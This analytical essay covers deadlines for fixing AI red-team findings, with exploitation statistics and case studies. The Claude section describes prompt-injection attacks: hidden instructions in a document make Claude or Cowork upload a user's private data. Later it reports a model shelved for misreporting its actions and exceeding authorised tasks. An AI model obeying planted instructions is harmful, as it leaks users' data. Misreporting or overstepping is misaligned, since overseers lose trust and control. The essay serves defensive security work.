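Without a CVE, the support company has to answer all the questions itself. The refund flaw is publicly exposed, because any customer can write a delivery note, and it gives an attacker partial control. The time limit is 14 days if an attacker could "reliably" automate the attack and 60 days if not, which is debatable for an attack that works 30% of the time. FedRAMP avoids much of this argument by requiring providers to assume that an attack can be automated unless they have evidence to the contrary.

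The KEV question causes a bigger problem. The catalogue identifies flaws by CVE, so the answer for the refund flaw would be "no" even if a thousand customers were already exploiting it. A company can fix this by asking instead whether anyone has exploited the flaw, at the company or elsewhere. For an exposed flaw that an attacker can exploit automatically, a "yes" would shorten the deadline from 14 days to 3.

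CISA's tree also handles chance badly. CERT/CC defines partial impact to include an "importantly low stochastic opportunity for total control", meaning that the attack could give total control but seldom does. If a prompt gives an attacker full control of an assistant in 2% of attempts, an attacker who automates 200 independent attempts has a 98% chance of at least one success. Rating this flaw's impact as partial would extend its repair deadline from 3 days to 14, even though the low success rate gives little protection against automated attacks.

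### Three clocks that go wrong

An AI finding's rating can become outdated before its repair deadline, because a model update, a better-worded prompt or a newly connected tool can make the attack more reliable or more damaging. A deadline based on the original rating would then be too late. FedRAMP's reporting rules account for this by requiring both the current rating and the earlier ones.

Some companies pause the clock while they wait for a vendor, which also distorts their repair times. Suppose a company forwards a finding to its vendor on day 2, receives a repair on day 92, and finishes testing and installing it on day 97. With the pause, the recorded repair time is 7 days, well within a 30-day limit, but attackers had 97 days to exploit the flaw. The pause may be fair to the engineers, who couldn't work on the repair while they waited, but the company should not use the 7-day figure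 to describe its risk.

The third difficulty is deciding when a repair deadline has been met. FedRAMP distinguishes between partial mitigation, full mitigation (the flaw still exists but the risk is negligible) and remediation. A new filter that cuts the refund attack's success rate from 30% to 3% is a partial mitigation. An ordinary ticketing system may offer only "open" and "closed", and an engineer close to a deadline has a good reason to mark a partly mitigated flaw "closed".

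FedRAMP's rules allow a similar mistake. A flaw no longer counts as reachable from the internet once the provider intercepts the inputs that trigger it. FedRAMP's example of a flaw that attackers could reach through other systems is Log4Shell, found in a widely used logging component in 2021. Filtering is a weaker reason to extend the deadline for prompt injection than for a flaw like Log4Shell, because a reworded attack may get past the filter. A provider that trusted its filter would extend the deadline for an N4 flaw in Class C from 4 days to 8.

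### A deadline table for the support assistant

These problems are easier to manage with two deadlines, a short one for containing the damage and a longer one for the repair. The table gives an example for the support company, and its numbers don't come from any official standard.

| Finding | Contain within | Repair within | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk, any customer can reach it | 2 days | 45 days | Cap refunds, then move refund decisions into ordinary code |
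| High risk, requires a staff login | 5 days | 45 days | Block the settings page that runs commands, then rebuild it |
| Medium risk | 14 days | 90 days | Filter out internal staff notes, then stop the assistant from reading them |
| Low risk | No limit | Next planned release | Stop the assistant from answering in rhyme when a note tells it to |
| Weakness with no known fix | 14 days | No date; review every 3 months and after any change of model or tools | Restrict the tools that text in an order can trigger |

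Both deadlines are counted from when the report arrives. The testers' rating applies until someone changes it, so a dispute alone doesn't extend either deadline. The first deadline is met when someone shows that the containment works, and the second when the company passes a retest with enough attempts and enough different wordings.

The 45-day limit is based on how long the work takes. The refund redesign takes one engineer 25 working days, or 35 calendar days, which leaves ten days for retesting. One engineer could not meet a stricter 30-day limit. If all 13 high-risk findings arrived at once, fixing them within 45 days would take more than one engineer.

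The company also needs the second deadline because the redesign is hard to justify on cost once refunds are capped. By day 45, the company must either finish the redesign or have a named person sign that the cap is enough, with a review if anyone raises the cap. Waiting for a vendor doesn't pause either deadline. The person who would bear the loss can extend the repair deadline by 30 days at a time, provided that the containment still works. Managers then see a vendor's delay as a series of extensions, whereas pausing the deadline would hide it.

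### Why executives think deadlines are met

In Cobalt's 2026 survey of about 450 security professionals, 57% of executives but only 15% of practitioners said their organisation consistently meets its remediation deadlines. Meanwhile, 77% of practitioners and 37% of executives said meeting them was a struggle.

Some of the gap could come from the survey itself. The published accounts don't indicate that the executives and practitioners work for the same companies, and respondents may have understood "consistently" differently. But 42 points is a large gap, and ordinary reporting habits could produce much of it.

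Suppose a team has 20 findings whose deadlines have all passed. It closed 11 on time and one late, and eight are still open. The on-time rate is 92% counting only closed findings, but 55% counting all 20. Executives may see the higher figure while engineers see the eight overdue tickets. Pausing the clock, extending deadlines and lowering severity ratings widen this gap by improving the reported figures without repairing anything. Engineers may also be reluctant to tell an executive that a promised deadline was never realistic.

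Cobalt calls the gap a "governance failure" and recommends that leaders and practitioners share a live view of deadlines. This would help only if the view includes open findings and shows how long deadlines have been paused.

The practitioners are probably closer to the truth. Cobalt says that companies often set a 7-day target, while the median organisation takes 39 days to resolve high-risk findings. Even the fastest tenth of Cobalt's customers, with a half-life of 10 days, would close only about 38% of their high-risk findings within 7 days if they closed a constant share of the remaining findings each day. To close 90% in that time, a company would need a half-life of about two days. Engineers who fix the easy flaws first would do somewhat better in the first week. Still, a 7-day limit for every high-risk finding seems unrealistic, though it may be reasonable for the few that are critical.

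### What "4.5 times" refers to

Cobalt promotes continuous testing as the way to meet deadlines, and its best-known figure for this has changed as it has been repeated. In its April 2026 press release, Cobalt says organisations that test continuously and programmatically are 4.5 times more likely to resolve critical findings within three days than those that test for compliance or ad hoc. The Cyentia Institute, which analysed the data, gives the same comparison.

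Cobalt's page for its *Pulse* report restates this as organisations "remediating critical AI findings 4.5x faster than their peers". The original claim is about the chance of meeting a three-day limit, not speed, and it isn't specific to AI. Further down, the page uses "4.5x more likely" but calls the three days an SLA, as if every company had adopted that limit.

Suppose one company closes 45% of its critical findings in three days and another closes 10%, and both take 40 days to close the rest. The first company is 4.5 times as likely to close a finding within three days, but it is only about one and a half times as fast on average, taking about 23 days per finding against 36.

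A ratio also leaves out the underlying rates, which could be 45% and 10% or 9% and 2%. The comparison probably comes from the survey, since that is where companies described their approach to testing. If so, respondents also estimated their own repair times, and the same survey shows how much they disagree about deadlines. Companies with well-run engineering teams may also be more likely to adopt continuous testing. The figure is a reason to look into continuous testing, but it doesn't show that buying more tests makes repairs faster.

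### What the laboratories promise

In 2025, Anthropic made an unusually explicit commitment to fast repair, but it did not specify a number of days. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the safeguards, called ASL-3, that Anthropic introduced with Claude Opus 4, mainly to stop people from using the model to develop weapons capable of mass casualties. One of the seven criteria for the deployment safeguards was "rapid remediation", which required Anthropic to show that it would find and repair any jailbreak promptly enough to keep the system from meaningfully helping someone cause a catastrophe.

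In the same document, Anthropic set a looser time frame, aiming to reinforce its classifiers against a new jailbreak "within days to weeks", depending on the threat. One way is to retrain the classifiers on generated variations of the attack, though this works less well against attacks unlike the original. Plans from October 2024 on Anthropic's policy page (Anthropic, 2026) describe changing the model's prompt to reinforce its safety constraints when a patch isn't immediately possible, which would contain the problem until it can be repaired.

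Days or weeks may be fast enough for this threat. Anthropic expects that someone trying to build a weapon would mostly need help over a long period and many conversations, so closing a jailbreak after a week could still interrupt the project. The same response time would be too slow for a flaw that lets an attacker steal a password in one message. Because the criterion describes an outcome, outsiders can't easily tell when Anthropic has missed it.

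Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in February 2026. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, commits Anthropic to "maintain or improve" the ASL-3 protections and names several of them, including classifiers, bug bounties and red teaming. It no longer lists rapid remediation as a separate criterion. Anthropic says it found fixed lists of controls "overly rigid" when planning for more capable models. This is a weak reason to drop the repair criterion, which already let Anthropic choose its methods. Anthropic does promise to keep safeguards as described in its regular Risk Reports or report noteworthy changes. A slower response to jailbreaks might therefore become public, but only if a Risk Report had described the faster response.

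OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the company fixed two flaws in ChatGPT Agent within one business day of the report. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found the flaws in July 2025. Under certain circumstances, they could have let an attacker take remote control of the computer systems available to the agent in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user was logged in.

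CAISI's testers at first thought that other protections would stop anyone from exploiting the two flaws. They then combined the flaws with an attack that hijacks the AI agent, and the full chain worked about half the time. A company that rated each flaw separately on the first day could have given both a long deadline. The repair was fast partly because the chain included conventional software flaws, which engineers can often correct directly, and because breaking any necessary link stops the whole attack. OpenAI also controls the product and could change it for every user without waiting for a vendor.

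The one-day figure comes from OpenAI and covers only the flaws that CAISI reported. Another flaw in the same product took longer to fix. The security vendor Aurascape (2025) says it reported the flaw on 4 August 2025, and that OpenAI confirmed it the same day and patched it within two weeks.

OpenAI gives no repair times for the more than a dozen reports it received from the UK's AI Security Institute, which was testing safeguards against biological misuse. Some reports led to product fixes, others to changes in how OpenAI enforces its policies, and others to further classifier training. The institute tested prototypes, OpenAI strengthened them, and the institute attacked again. The two met roughly once a week from May into August. By the end, the institute needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal attack, and developing one triggered many warnings that could have gotten a real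 attacker banned. The institute judged that the safeguards had improved substantially, but OpenAI could not have marked the weakness closed on any single day.

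## How open findings turn into harm

The flaw behind an open finding does no damage until someone exploits it or runs into it by accident. Most flaws never reach that point, so a company can leave one finding open for years without losing anything. But the more findings it leaves open, the more likely at least one of them is to cause harm.

### The arithmetic of a list

Suppose each open finding has the same probability p that somebody exploits it within a year. Suppose also that the findings are independent, meaning that what happens to one has no effect on the others. One finding gets through the year unexploited with probability 1 − p, and n findings all do so with probability (1 − p)^n. Therefore:

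chance of at least one exploitation = 1 − (1 − p)^n

The support company has 8 high-risk findings open. If each has a 2% chance of being exploited within a year, the chance that somebody exploits at least one of them in that time is 15%. The company's backlog grows by 48 findings a year if 12 arrive each month and engineers close 8. For 48 open findings, the chance is 62%. The 2% is an assumption, and the results depend heavily on it.

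| Open findings | p = 0.5% | p = 2% | p = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 2% | 5% |
| 8 | 4% | 15% | 34% |
| 48 | 21% | 62% | 91% |
| 80 | 33% | 80% | 98% |

A long list of open findings makes each repair look less useful than it is. If each finding has a 2% chance of being exploited, closing one of 8 lowers the chance of at least one exploitation by 1.7 percentage points. Closing one of 48 lowers it by only 0.8, because one of the other 47 may well cause an incident anyway. The expected number of exploited findings, n × p, falls by 0.02 in both cases. This number is the better guide for a company with a large backlog, since second and third incidents cost money too.

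Risk also builds up over time. Eight findings open for three years carry the same risk as 24 open for one year, about 38%. Cyentia measured half-lives of 10 days in the best tenth of organisations and 249 in the worst. If two companies each receive 13 high-risk findings and close them at those rates, the chance that somebody exploits a finding before the company closes it is about 1% for the fast company and 23% for the slow one.

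### How often attackers use a known flaw

Nobody publishes p for AI red-team findings, and the nearest measurements cover flaws in the public CVE catalogue. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) counts 495 flaws that his employer, VulnCheck, added to its list of exploited vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026. That is 1.4% of the number of CVEs published in the same period, down from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023.

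An assumed 2% falls between those figures, but it is a yearly probability for one company, whereas VulnCheck counts a flaw once if attackers have exploited it anywhere. Most companies with that flaw may never have been attacked through it, so the probability for any one of them is lower. On the other hand, a red team has already made its attack work on the company's own product, while many CVEs describe flaws that nobody has turned into a working attack. The refund attack also takes no technical skill, only a sentence in a delivery note.

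Garrity looked separately at 1,061 vulnerabilities that people had found with help from AI, mostly in software other than AI products. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, so AI tools don't seem to find unusually dangerous flaws. With only 14 cases, though, the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.7% to 2.2%. The two percentages are also calculated differently, since the 1.3% is a share of one fixed set of flaws, while the 1.4% divides newly exploited flaws, some of them old, by newly published ones. Garrity warns that exploitation often comes months or years after publication, so more of the recent flaws in both sets may yet be exploited.

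Garrity's figures for Anthropic's Project Glasswing, in which Claude searches software for flaws, have a larger gap. Anthropic reported 23,019 findings, but Garrity could trace only 126 to published CVEs, one of which attackers had exploited. Outsiders can't follow what happens to a finding without a CVE, so that one case is little evidence of how often attackers have exploited the other 22,893.

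Published CVEs rose 45% from the previous six months, while newly exploited flaws rose 10%. Attackers exploited roughly 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, about as many as in comparable periods of 2024 and 2025. Attackers' time and interest seem to limit exploitation more than the supply of flaws does. If so, p falls for the average flaw when the industry finds many more flaws, and the formula exaggerates the effect of a sudden large increase in findings.

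This is less reassuring for a company whose flaw is exposed and easy to exploit, because attackers with more flaws to choose from can pick the convenient ones. Attackers also seem to be moving faster. The median time from a CVE's publication to evidence of exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026, and in 23% of cases the evidence dated from publication day or earlier.

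AI products accounted for 28 of the 495 exploited flaws. VulnCheck runs deliberately vulnerable machines to see what attackers do with them. On those running LangFlow, a tool for building AI applications, attackers used two flaws to steal credentials and install cryptocurrency-mining software. Neither flaw was in CISA's catalogue, and CISA had listed only 12 of the 61 flaws that VulnCheck saw exploited on its own machines. A company that uses the catalogue to set repair deadlines will therefore sometimes treat a flaw as unexploited when attackers are already using it.

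VulnCheck sells data on which flaws attackers use, so a low overall rate of exploitation suits its business. Customers would have no reason to pay for a list of exploited flaws if attackers used most of them.

### What the survey of incidents adds

VulnCheck measures how many flaws led to attacks. For *2026 State of Modern Application & AI Security* (2026), the Cloud Security Alliance instead surveyed more than 900 security leaders and practitioners in January 2026, asking whether organisations already knew about the flaws behind their incidents. The survey's sponsor, Miggo Security, sells software that blocks attacks on unrepaired flaws. The questions covered applications in general, not only AI products.

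In Cloud Security Alliance's *Proof is the Application Security Bottleneck* (2026), 45% of respondents who had had an incident in a live product said it involved a vulnerability that their security team had identified before release, and 46% said it involved one the team had missed. Failures to repair and failures to find seem to have contributed about equally.

The 45% isn't the probability that a known flaw will cause harm, because the survey didn't count every known flaw that organisations released, exploited or not. Both 45% and VulnCheck's 1.4% can be right, because a company with hundreds of known flaws can expect an incident from one of them even if each is unlikely to cause one.

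The headline of the alliance's press release is that over 80% of organisations that miss a 24-hour repair window report incidents involving known vulnerabilities. Among organisations that meet the window, 77% also report such incidents.

| Usual time to repair serious flaws in live products | Share of respondents | Had an incident involving a known flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Within 24 hours | 9% | 77% |
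| 1–3 days | 39% | 64% |
| 4–7 days | 35% | 97% |

The Cloud Security Alliance's press release compares the 97% only with the 77%, and the later article compares it only with the 64%. Each comparison makes faster repair look steadily safer, but the three figures together do not. If the shares apply to about 900 respondents, the fastest group has around 80 organisations, and its 13-point difference from the next group is probably too large to be chance. Some of these organisations may have learned to repair quickly after a bad incident, or they may notice more incidents because they watch their systems closely. Either way, the survey can't establish how much harm faster repair prevents.

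In this survey, 83% of respondents say they repair serious flaws within a week, but the median organisation in Cobalt's records takes 39 days to repair high-risk findings. Respondents may have been thinking of urgent patches or of their target repair times.

In SC Media's *Most organizations that miss 24-hour patch window report breaches*, Miggo's chief executive, Daniel Shechter, describes an experiment at his company. After an open-source project released a patch, a researcher needed 60 minutes and $10 worth of AI use to work out the flaw and build an attack on it. This is one anecdote from a seller of protection, but if it is typical, exploitation becomes much more likely on the day a supplier publishes a repair, and customers who delay installing it are worse off than they were before it existed.

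Both VulnCheck and the survey probably miss some harm from AI products. About 70% of respondents have AI components in live products, but 82% can't see in real time what those components are doing. A company in that position could easily overlook a fraudulent refund, since the record would show an ordinary refund issued by its own assistant.

### Products that fail together

The formula assumes independent findings, but AI findings often share a cause. Suppose all 8 of the support company's high-risk findings depend on the same weakness in the rented model, and there is a 2% chance each year that somebody publishes a prompt that exploits it. Each finding still has a 2% chance of being exploited, but the chance that at least one is exploited is also 2%, compared with 15% if the findings were independent. If the prompt is published, the company faces eight incidents at once. If half of each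 finding's risk comes from the shared weakness and half from separate causes, the chance that at least one is exploited is about 9%.

When findings share a cause, the expected number exploited stays the same, but the bad years are much worse. Suppose 1,000 companies each run an assistant with a 2% chance of a serious failure in a year. If the failures are independent, about 20 companies have one in a typical year, and rarely more than 30. If the assistants all run on one model and the failure comes from that model, all 1,000 fail together in one year out of 50, on average, and none fail in the other years.

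A company that sets its repair budget by its own expected loss would spend the same amount in both situations. The second is more dangerous for everyone else, because 1,000 companies would need help from the same laboratory in the same week. After years without an incident, those companies would also come to believe the flaw is harmless, which encourages the normalization of deviance.

Shared packages can cause the same trouble as shared models. Woo (2026) reports, from Orca Security's scans, that 81% of organisations deploying AI packages have at least one known vulnerability. Like Orca's other figures, this one is based on flawed versions found on machines, not on working attacks. But it suggests how many organisations would have to act at the same time if somebody found an easy way to exploit a popular package.

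### Minor flaws that combine

Findings are also not independent when an attacker can use one flaw to reach another. A list of n findings contains n(n − 1) ÷ 2 pairs, so doubling a backlog from 40 findings to 80 roughly quadruples the number of pairs, from 780 to 3,160. If one pair in 200 combines into a serious attack, 40 findings contain about four serious attacks that aren't on the list, and 80 findings contain about 16.

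The one-in-200 figure is invented, and the real share must vary a lot. Flaws in unrelated products usually can't be combined, but findings about one AI product often can, because the same assistant reads the customer's text, holds the company's data and operates the tools.

Suppose the support company's testers correctly rate two findings as low-risk, but nobody rates the risk of the two combined. In the first, the assistant follows harmless instructions in delivery notes, such as answering in rhyme. In the second, it displays web links without checking where they lead. A stranger who sends somebody a gift can write the delivery note, and could use it to make the assistant show the recipient a link to a fake payment page when they ask where the parcel is.

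Flaws that seem minor on their own can combine into a working attack. CAISI's testers found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that they at first thought unexploitable, but could use them in an attack once they added a third step. Severity ratings rarely reflect this risk because testers normally score each finding separately. A company could ask its testers to spend the last day of a test trying to combine the minor findings, which would cost far less than repairing all of them.

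### Old findings that become more serious

An open finding can also become more serious when the product changes. Under Cobalt's scheme, which multiplies likelihood by impact, a delivery-note flaw with a likelihood of 4 and an impact of 1 scores 4, which is minor. If the company later lets the assistant change delivery addresses, a thief could redirect other people's parcels. The impact might rise to 4 and the score to 16, which is high, but the finding will still be listed as minor until somebody reassesses it.

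The number of people a flaw affects matters just as much. A flaw that a company accepted during a trial with 50 customers is a different risk with 50,000, even though the code is the same. So p tends to rise over time for findings in successful AI products, as the products gain users, tools and access to data. Their owners seldom connect these changes to a list of findings that a tester wrote a year earlier.

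Two flaws with well-documented warnings illustrate how this happens. One led to attacks on a large scale. The other has led only to demonstrations.

### Ray: a disputed flaw and two campaigns

The company Anyscale maintains Ray, open-source software that spreads AI work across a cluster of machines. Ray runs whatever code its users submit, and its default configuration didn't require a login. Anybody who could reach a cluster's control page over the network could therefore run commands on its machines.

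The security firm Bishop Fox (2023) notified Anyscale of the missing login and two other flaws on 28 August 2023. Around the same time, the researcher Bryce Bearchell reported the missing login through a bounty platform, which closed his reports because Anyscale considered the behaviour intentional.

Anyscale explained its decision on 30 November, two days after the flaw appeared in the public catalogue. By then it had repaired four of the five flaws that researchers had reported. The fifth was the missing login, which Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) describes as neither a vulnerability nor a bug. The company argued that Ray exists to run other people's code, so its users have to keep untrusted people away from the whole cluster. Anyscale had considered adding a login but feared that users would trust it too much and neglect to secure the surrounding network. It still accepted that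 "reasonable minds can differ" and promised to add one in a future release.

This was a reasoned risk acceptance, and better documented than most. But the reasoning depended on users keeping their clusters off the public internet, which Anyscale couldn't enforce and many users didn't do.

In March 2024, Oligo Security, which sells software that monitors running applications, announced that attackers were exploiting the flaw. Oligo's *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised* describes attackers who installed cryptocurrency miners and had access to database passwords, private keys, and tokens for payment and AI services. Oligo says many victims had no warning because the catalogue marked the flaw as "disputed" after Anyscale objected, and many scanners ignore disputed entries. Google's database of open-source vulnerabilities didn't list it either. Anyscale's refusal therefore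 left the flaw unfixed and also prevented many of the warnings users would otherwise have received.

Some of Oligo's claims go further than its evidence. It estimates that the compromised machines are worth almost a billion dollars, but that is roughly what the computing power would cost, not what the victims lost. It says the attacks had lasted seven months because an internet address that attackers used in February 2024 had been accepting similar connections since 5 September 2023, eight days after Bishop Fox's private warning. If the first attack happened on that date, even a prompt repair would have come too late for the first victims, but the connections could have had another purpose. MITRE ATT&CK's *ShadowRay*, a public record of the campaign, gives the same starting month but cites Oligo for it, so it isn't independent evidence.

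Anyscale told TechTarget that it had received no reports of exploitation. In its *Update on Ray CVE-2023-48022*, Anyscale acknowledged Oligo's evidence, attributed the problem to "misconfigured" clusters and released a free tool that let users check whether their clusters were exposed. Anyscale's own hosted version of Ray required a login and was not affected.

The warning before the second campaign was stronger than before the first, because it was already public that attackers were using the flaw. Anyscale had responded with the checking tool and more guidance. In November 2025, *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) reported that new attackers were exploiting the same flaw, possibly since September 2024. These attackers used each cluster to find and infect others, and they competed with rival groups for the machines.

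Lumelsky and Elbaz of Oligo counted more than 200,000 Ray servers reachable from the internet, up from a few thousand at the time of the first campaign. The count includes researchers' decoys, and Oligo had confirmed only some of the servers as vulnerable or compromised. Even so, the growth is large enough to matter. Although the flaw itself hadn't changed, more people were now relying on the condition under which Anyscale had accepted it.

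By December 2025, two years after the promise, users of Ray 2.52.0 and later could turn on a login, according to NVD's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail* (2023). That entry in the US government's vulnerability database still marks the flaw as disputed. The login was off by default. A second entry, NVD's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025), covered that default until it was rejected for conflicting with the first. The second entry recorded Anyscale's plan to turn the login on by default in a later release.

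An optional login helps careful users most, and they had probably isolated their clusters already. The people who left Ray open to the internet had generally not read the security guidance, so they are unlikely to find the new setting. A login on by default might have protected them in 2023. It wouldn't have prevented every attack, because some users would have switched it off or chosen a weak password, but attackers could no longer have taken over a cluster just by finding it.

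The dispute over Ray resembles the one over the Model Context Protocol, where Anthropic also left protection to the people who build on its code. The predicted attacks on Ray took place, and the protocol dispute lacked that kind of evidence.

### Claude: one flaw in two products

The second case concerns the isolated environment in which Claude runs code for its users. To stop attackers from using it to send out private data, Anthropic let this environment contact only a short list of internet addresses, which included Anthropic's own.

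*Claude Pirate*, a post on Johann Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, shows how an attacker could use Claude's ordinary features to steal a user's data. Claude could search the user's past conversations, run code and upload files. It could connect only to a list of approved addresses, but the list included Anthropic's own, and an attacker can have an Anthropic account. Rehberger hid instructions in a document, and when Claude read the document, it uploaded the user's data to Rehberger's account. Each feature was useful and the address list was a sensible restriction, but together they let a stranger read someone's private chats.

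Rehberger reported the flaw through HackerOne on 25 October 2025. An hour later, the report was closed as out of scope because the flaw was deemed a model safety issue, not a security issue. On 30 October, Anthropic reversed that decision, confirmed that such flaws were in scope, and attributed the closure to a problem in its process.

The reversal changed how the finding was classified but didn't lead to a repair. Anthropic had already advised users in its documentation to monitor Claude and stop it if it used data unexpectedly. Rehberger had suggested a firmer measure that would let the environment communicate only with the logged-in user's account. That wouldn't require the model to recognise an attack, so the lack of a complete repair for prompt injection is a poor excuse for leaving this finding open.

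On 12 January 2026, Anthropic released a preview of Claude Cowork, an agent for people who don't write software. Cowork can read and change files in folders on the user's computer. Two days later, the security firm PromptArmor published a demonstration of the same flaw in Cowork (date confirmed by Willison, 2026, *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*). In PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, a user asks Cowork to analyse some property documents with the help of a file found online. Hidden text in that file makes Cowork send the attacker a loan estimate containing partial social security numbers, without ever asking the user for approval.

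Between the two reports, 81 days had passed and the finding had become more serious in two ways. Claude could now reach folders of private documents, and the intended users were less able to spot an attack. PromptArmor calls the flaw "acknowledged but not remediated". (Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026) traces the flaw to Claude Code, the version for developers, but Rehberger had demonstrated it in Claude's chat product.)

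Anthropic warned users about prompt injection, advised them not to give Cowork access to sensitive files and told them to watch for suspicious actions. The advice about files was hard to reconcile with Anthropic's announcement, which presented organising a folder as a typical task. PromptArmor agreed with Willison that it was unfair to expect people who don't program to recognise suspicious actions.

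Anthropic planned to update Cowork's isolated environment after PromptArmor's report, according to *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* (Apostol, 2026). PromptArmor demonstrated its attack with its own documents, and neither it nor Rehberger reported a theft from a real user. The case is therefore weaker evidence of harm than Ray, but it is good evidence of how an open finding spreads, because Anthropic built the second product on the same environment as the first and so carried the flaw over.

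Rehberger's attack worked on his first try, then failed for some time because Claude treated the instructions as suspicious, until he found a version that worked. A retest with the original wording during that interval would have missed the flaw. PromptArmor's main demonstration used Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, but in another test the firm also got data to leak from Opus 4.5, which was better at resisting such attacks.

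Some incidents come from undiscovered flaws, as they did for 46% of respondents. The break-ins during Anthropic's evaluations in 2026 happened in an area that the company's April repair work had missed, so they look more like a failure to find flaws than a failure to fix them.

The Ray and Claude cases also became public because they had consequences. Companies must have declined many other reports without consequences, and hardly anybody writes about those. The two cases can show how a flaw becomes more serious after a company decides to leave it open, but VulnCheck's counts are a better guide to how often attackers exploit flaws.

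### What this means for fixing everything

Those counts are the best argument against fixing every finding. If attackers use one or two flaws in a hundred, most repairs will never stop an attack. At the support company, an average repair takes three days and costs $2,400. At a 2% yearly risk, a finding has about a 10% chance of being exploited over five years, so the repair pays for itself only if exploitation would cost more than about $25,000. For many low-risk findings, it would cost much less.

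Individual findings can be much more or less risky than the average, and the company can use these differences to decide which to repair first. Suppose it has 80 open findings. Ten are easy for any customer to exploit and have a 9% yearly risk each, while the other 70 have a 1% risk each. Attackers would exploit an average of 1.6 findings a year, the same as if all 80 had a 2% risk. Repairing the ten takes an eighth of the work of repairing all 80 and removes more than half of the expected exploitations. It also lowers the yearly chance of at least one exploitation from 81% to 51%.

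Ranking the findings and fixing the top ten is therefore a much better use of effort than working through them in order, but it still leaves the company with about an even chance of an incident from findings it judged unlikely to cause one.

The ranking also has to be roughly right. In the Cloud Security Alliance survey, 54% of respondents said their biggest difficulty in investigating live products was telling real threats from findings that nobody could exploit, while only 4% named staffing or skills. To repair flaws faster, respondents most wanted proof that an attacker could exploit them in the live product. Red-team findings usually come with much of that proof, so a company shouldn't rank them like scanner alerts.

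Combinations need a different approach, since no ranking of single findings will bring them to the top. A company can stop a combined attack by removing any one step that the attack needs. In a list of 40 findings, each one belongs to 39 of the 780 possible pairs, but some will form many more harmful pairs than others. In the support assistant, most of the harmful pairs probably start with text that the assistant follows as instructions. That weakness can't be completely repaired, but the company can limit what such text can trigger, which would weaken many combinations at once, including ones that nobody has thought of.

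Waiting to fix the remaining low-risk findings is reasonable only as long as the product stays roughly the same. Before the support company gives its assistant a new tool or offers it to many more customers, somebody should reread the old findings with that change in mind. At ten minutes each, 70 findings take about a day and a half.

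## What makes organisations act on findings

Rereading old findings before a launch achieves little if the company launches anyway. A release gate is a rule that blocks a launch while certain findings are open, unless a named person grants an exception.

A gate gives product managers a financial reason to speed up repairs. Suppose the support company wants its assistant to change delivery addresses and expects the feature to earn $2,000 a week. Without a gate, the 25-day refund redesign competes with the feature for engineers and probably loses. With a gate, the feature can't launch until the redesign is finished, so each week the redesign takes costs the product manager $2,000 in expected revenue and gives her a reason to find a second engineer. The makeup app's launch similarly depended on fixing what its testers found, because Apple could keep the app out of its store.

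A company that blocks releases over unfixed findings has to decide which findings count, whether a flaw must be fixed or only contained, and who can waive the rule. It also has to exempt releases that repair a flaw, since the rule would otherwise block them. Even a well-written rule has no effect on a product with no planned releases.

### Two laboratories and their gates

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests found the model more deceptive than its predecessor. It sometimes misreported what it had done and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". It did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations,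 according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*.

OpenAI had made GPT-6.1 Astra more persistent, so it gave up less often on difficult tasks. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a choice between that persistence and keeping the model within its limits. A repair would therefore have reduced the persistence that made the model worth releasing.

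The decision is good evidence that test results can stop a launch, because OpenAI gave up a planned product the day before its annual developer conference. It is weaker evidence that they will do so reliably, because OpenAI ran the tests, set the standard and judged the result itself. The UK's AI Security Institute had also found worrying behaviour in GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI did release. Mint reports that this model was more likely than two older ones to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations.

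The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, defined levels of capability and the safeguards each one needed. Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put those safeguards in place in time, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. The February 2026 version dropped that commitment. Under the new policy, Anthropic would not stop developing a model it considered dangerous if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*.

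Anthropic argues in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this has not yet happened.

The argument has some force against an open-ended pause, but much less against delaying a launch for a few weeks to fix a particular flaw. Nine months later, Anthropic itself paused the general release of new advanced models, along with the six-week training delay, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that the company is waiting until its systems for detecting and preventing misuse reach a higher standard. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic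 hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. Other factors may have contributed to the rise, but investors evidently didn't panic.

In April, Anthropic amended the policy to make clear that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. Both laboratories therefore stopped launches by choice, since Anthropic had withdrawn its pledge to do so and the other laboratory had no published pledge. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can change it at any time. He also writes that the rewrite broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions. A company can always rewrite a voluntary pledge, and the main deterrent is embarrassment, which did not stop Anthropic in February.

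### Owners, dates and expiry

A named owner needs a budget, because without one they can only ask other managers for engineers. The Pentagon's auditors blamed its open findings on missing owners and funding. Suppose the support company gives its head of support 30 engineer-days a quarter, worth $24,000, to fix findings. She can then schedule the refund redesign herself, and if she accepts the risk instead, she can't blame a lack of staff. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer approves development and deployment decisions and oversees the allocation of sufficient resources to the policy. It makes sense to combine these powers, because an officer who could only block releases would depend on others to make them safe.

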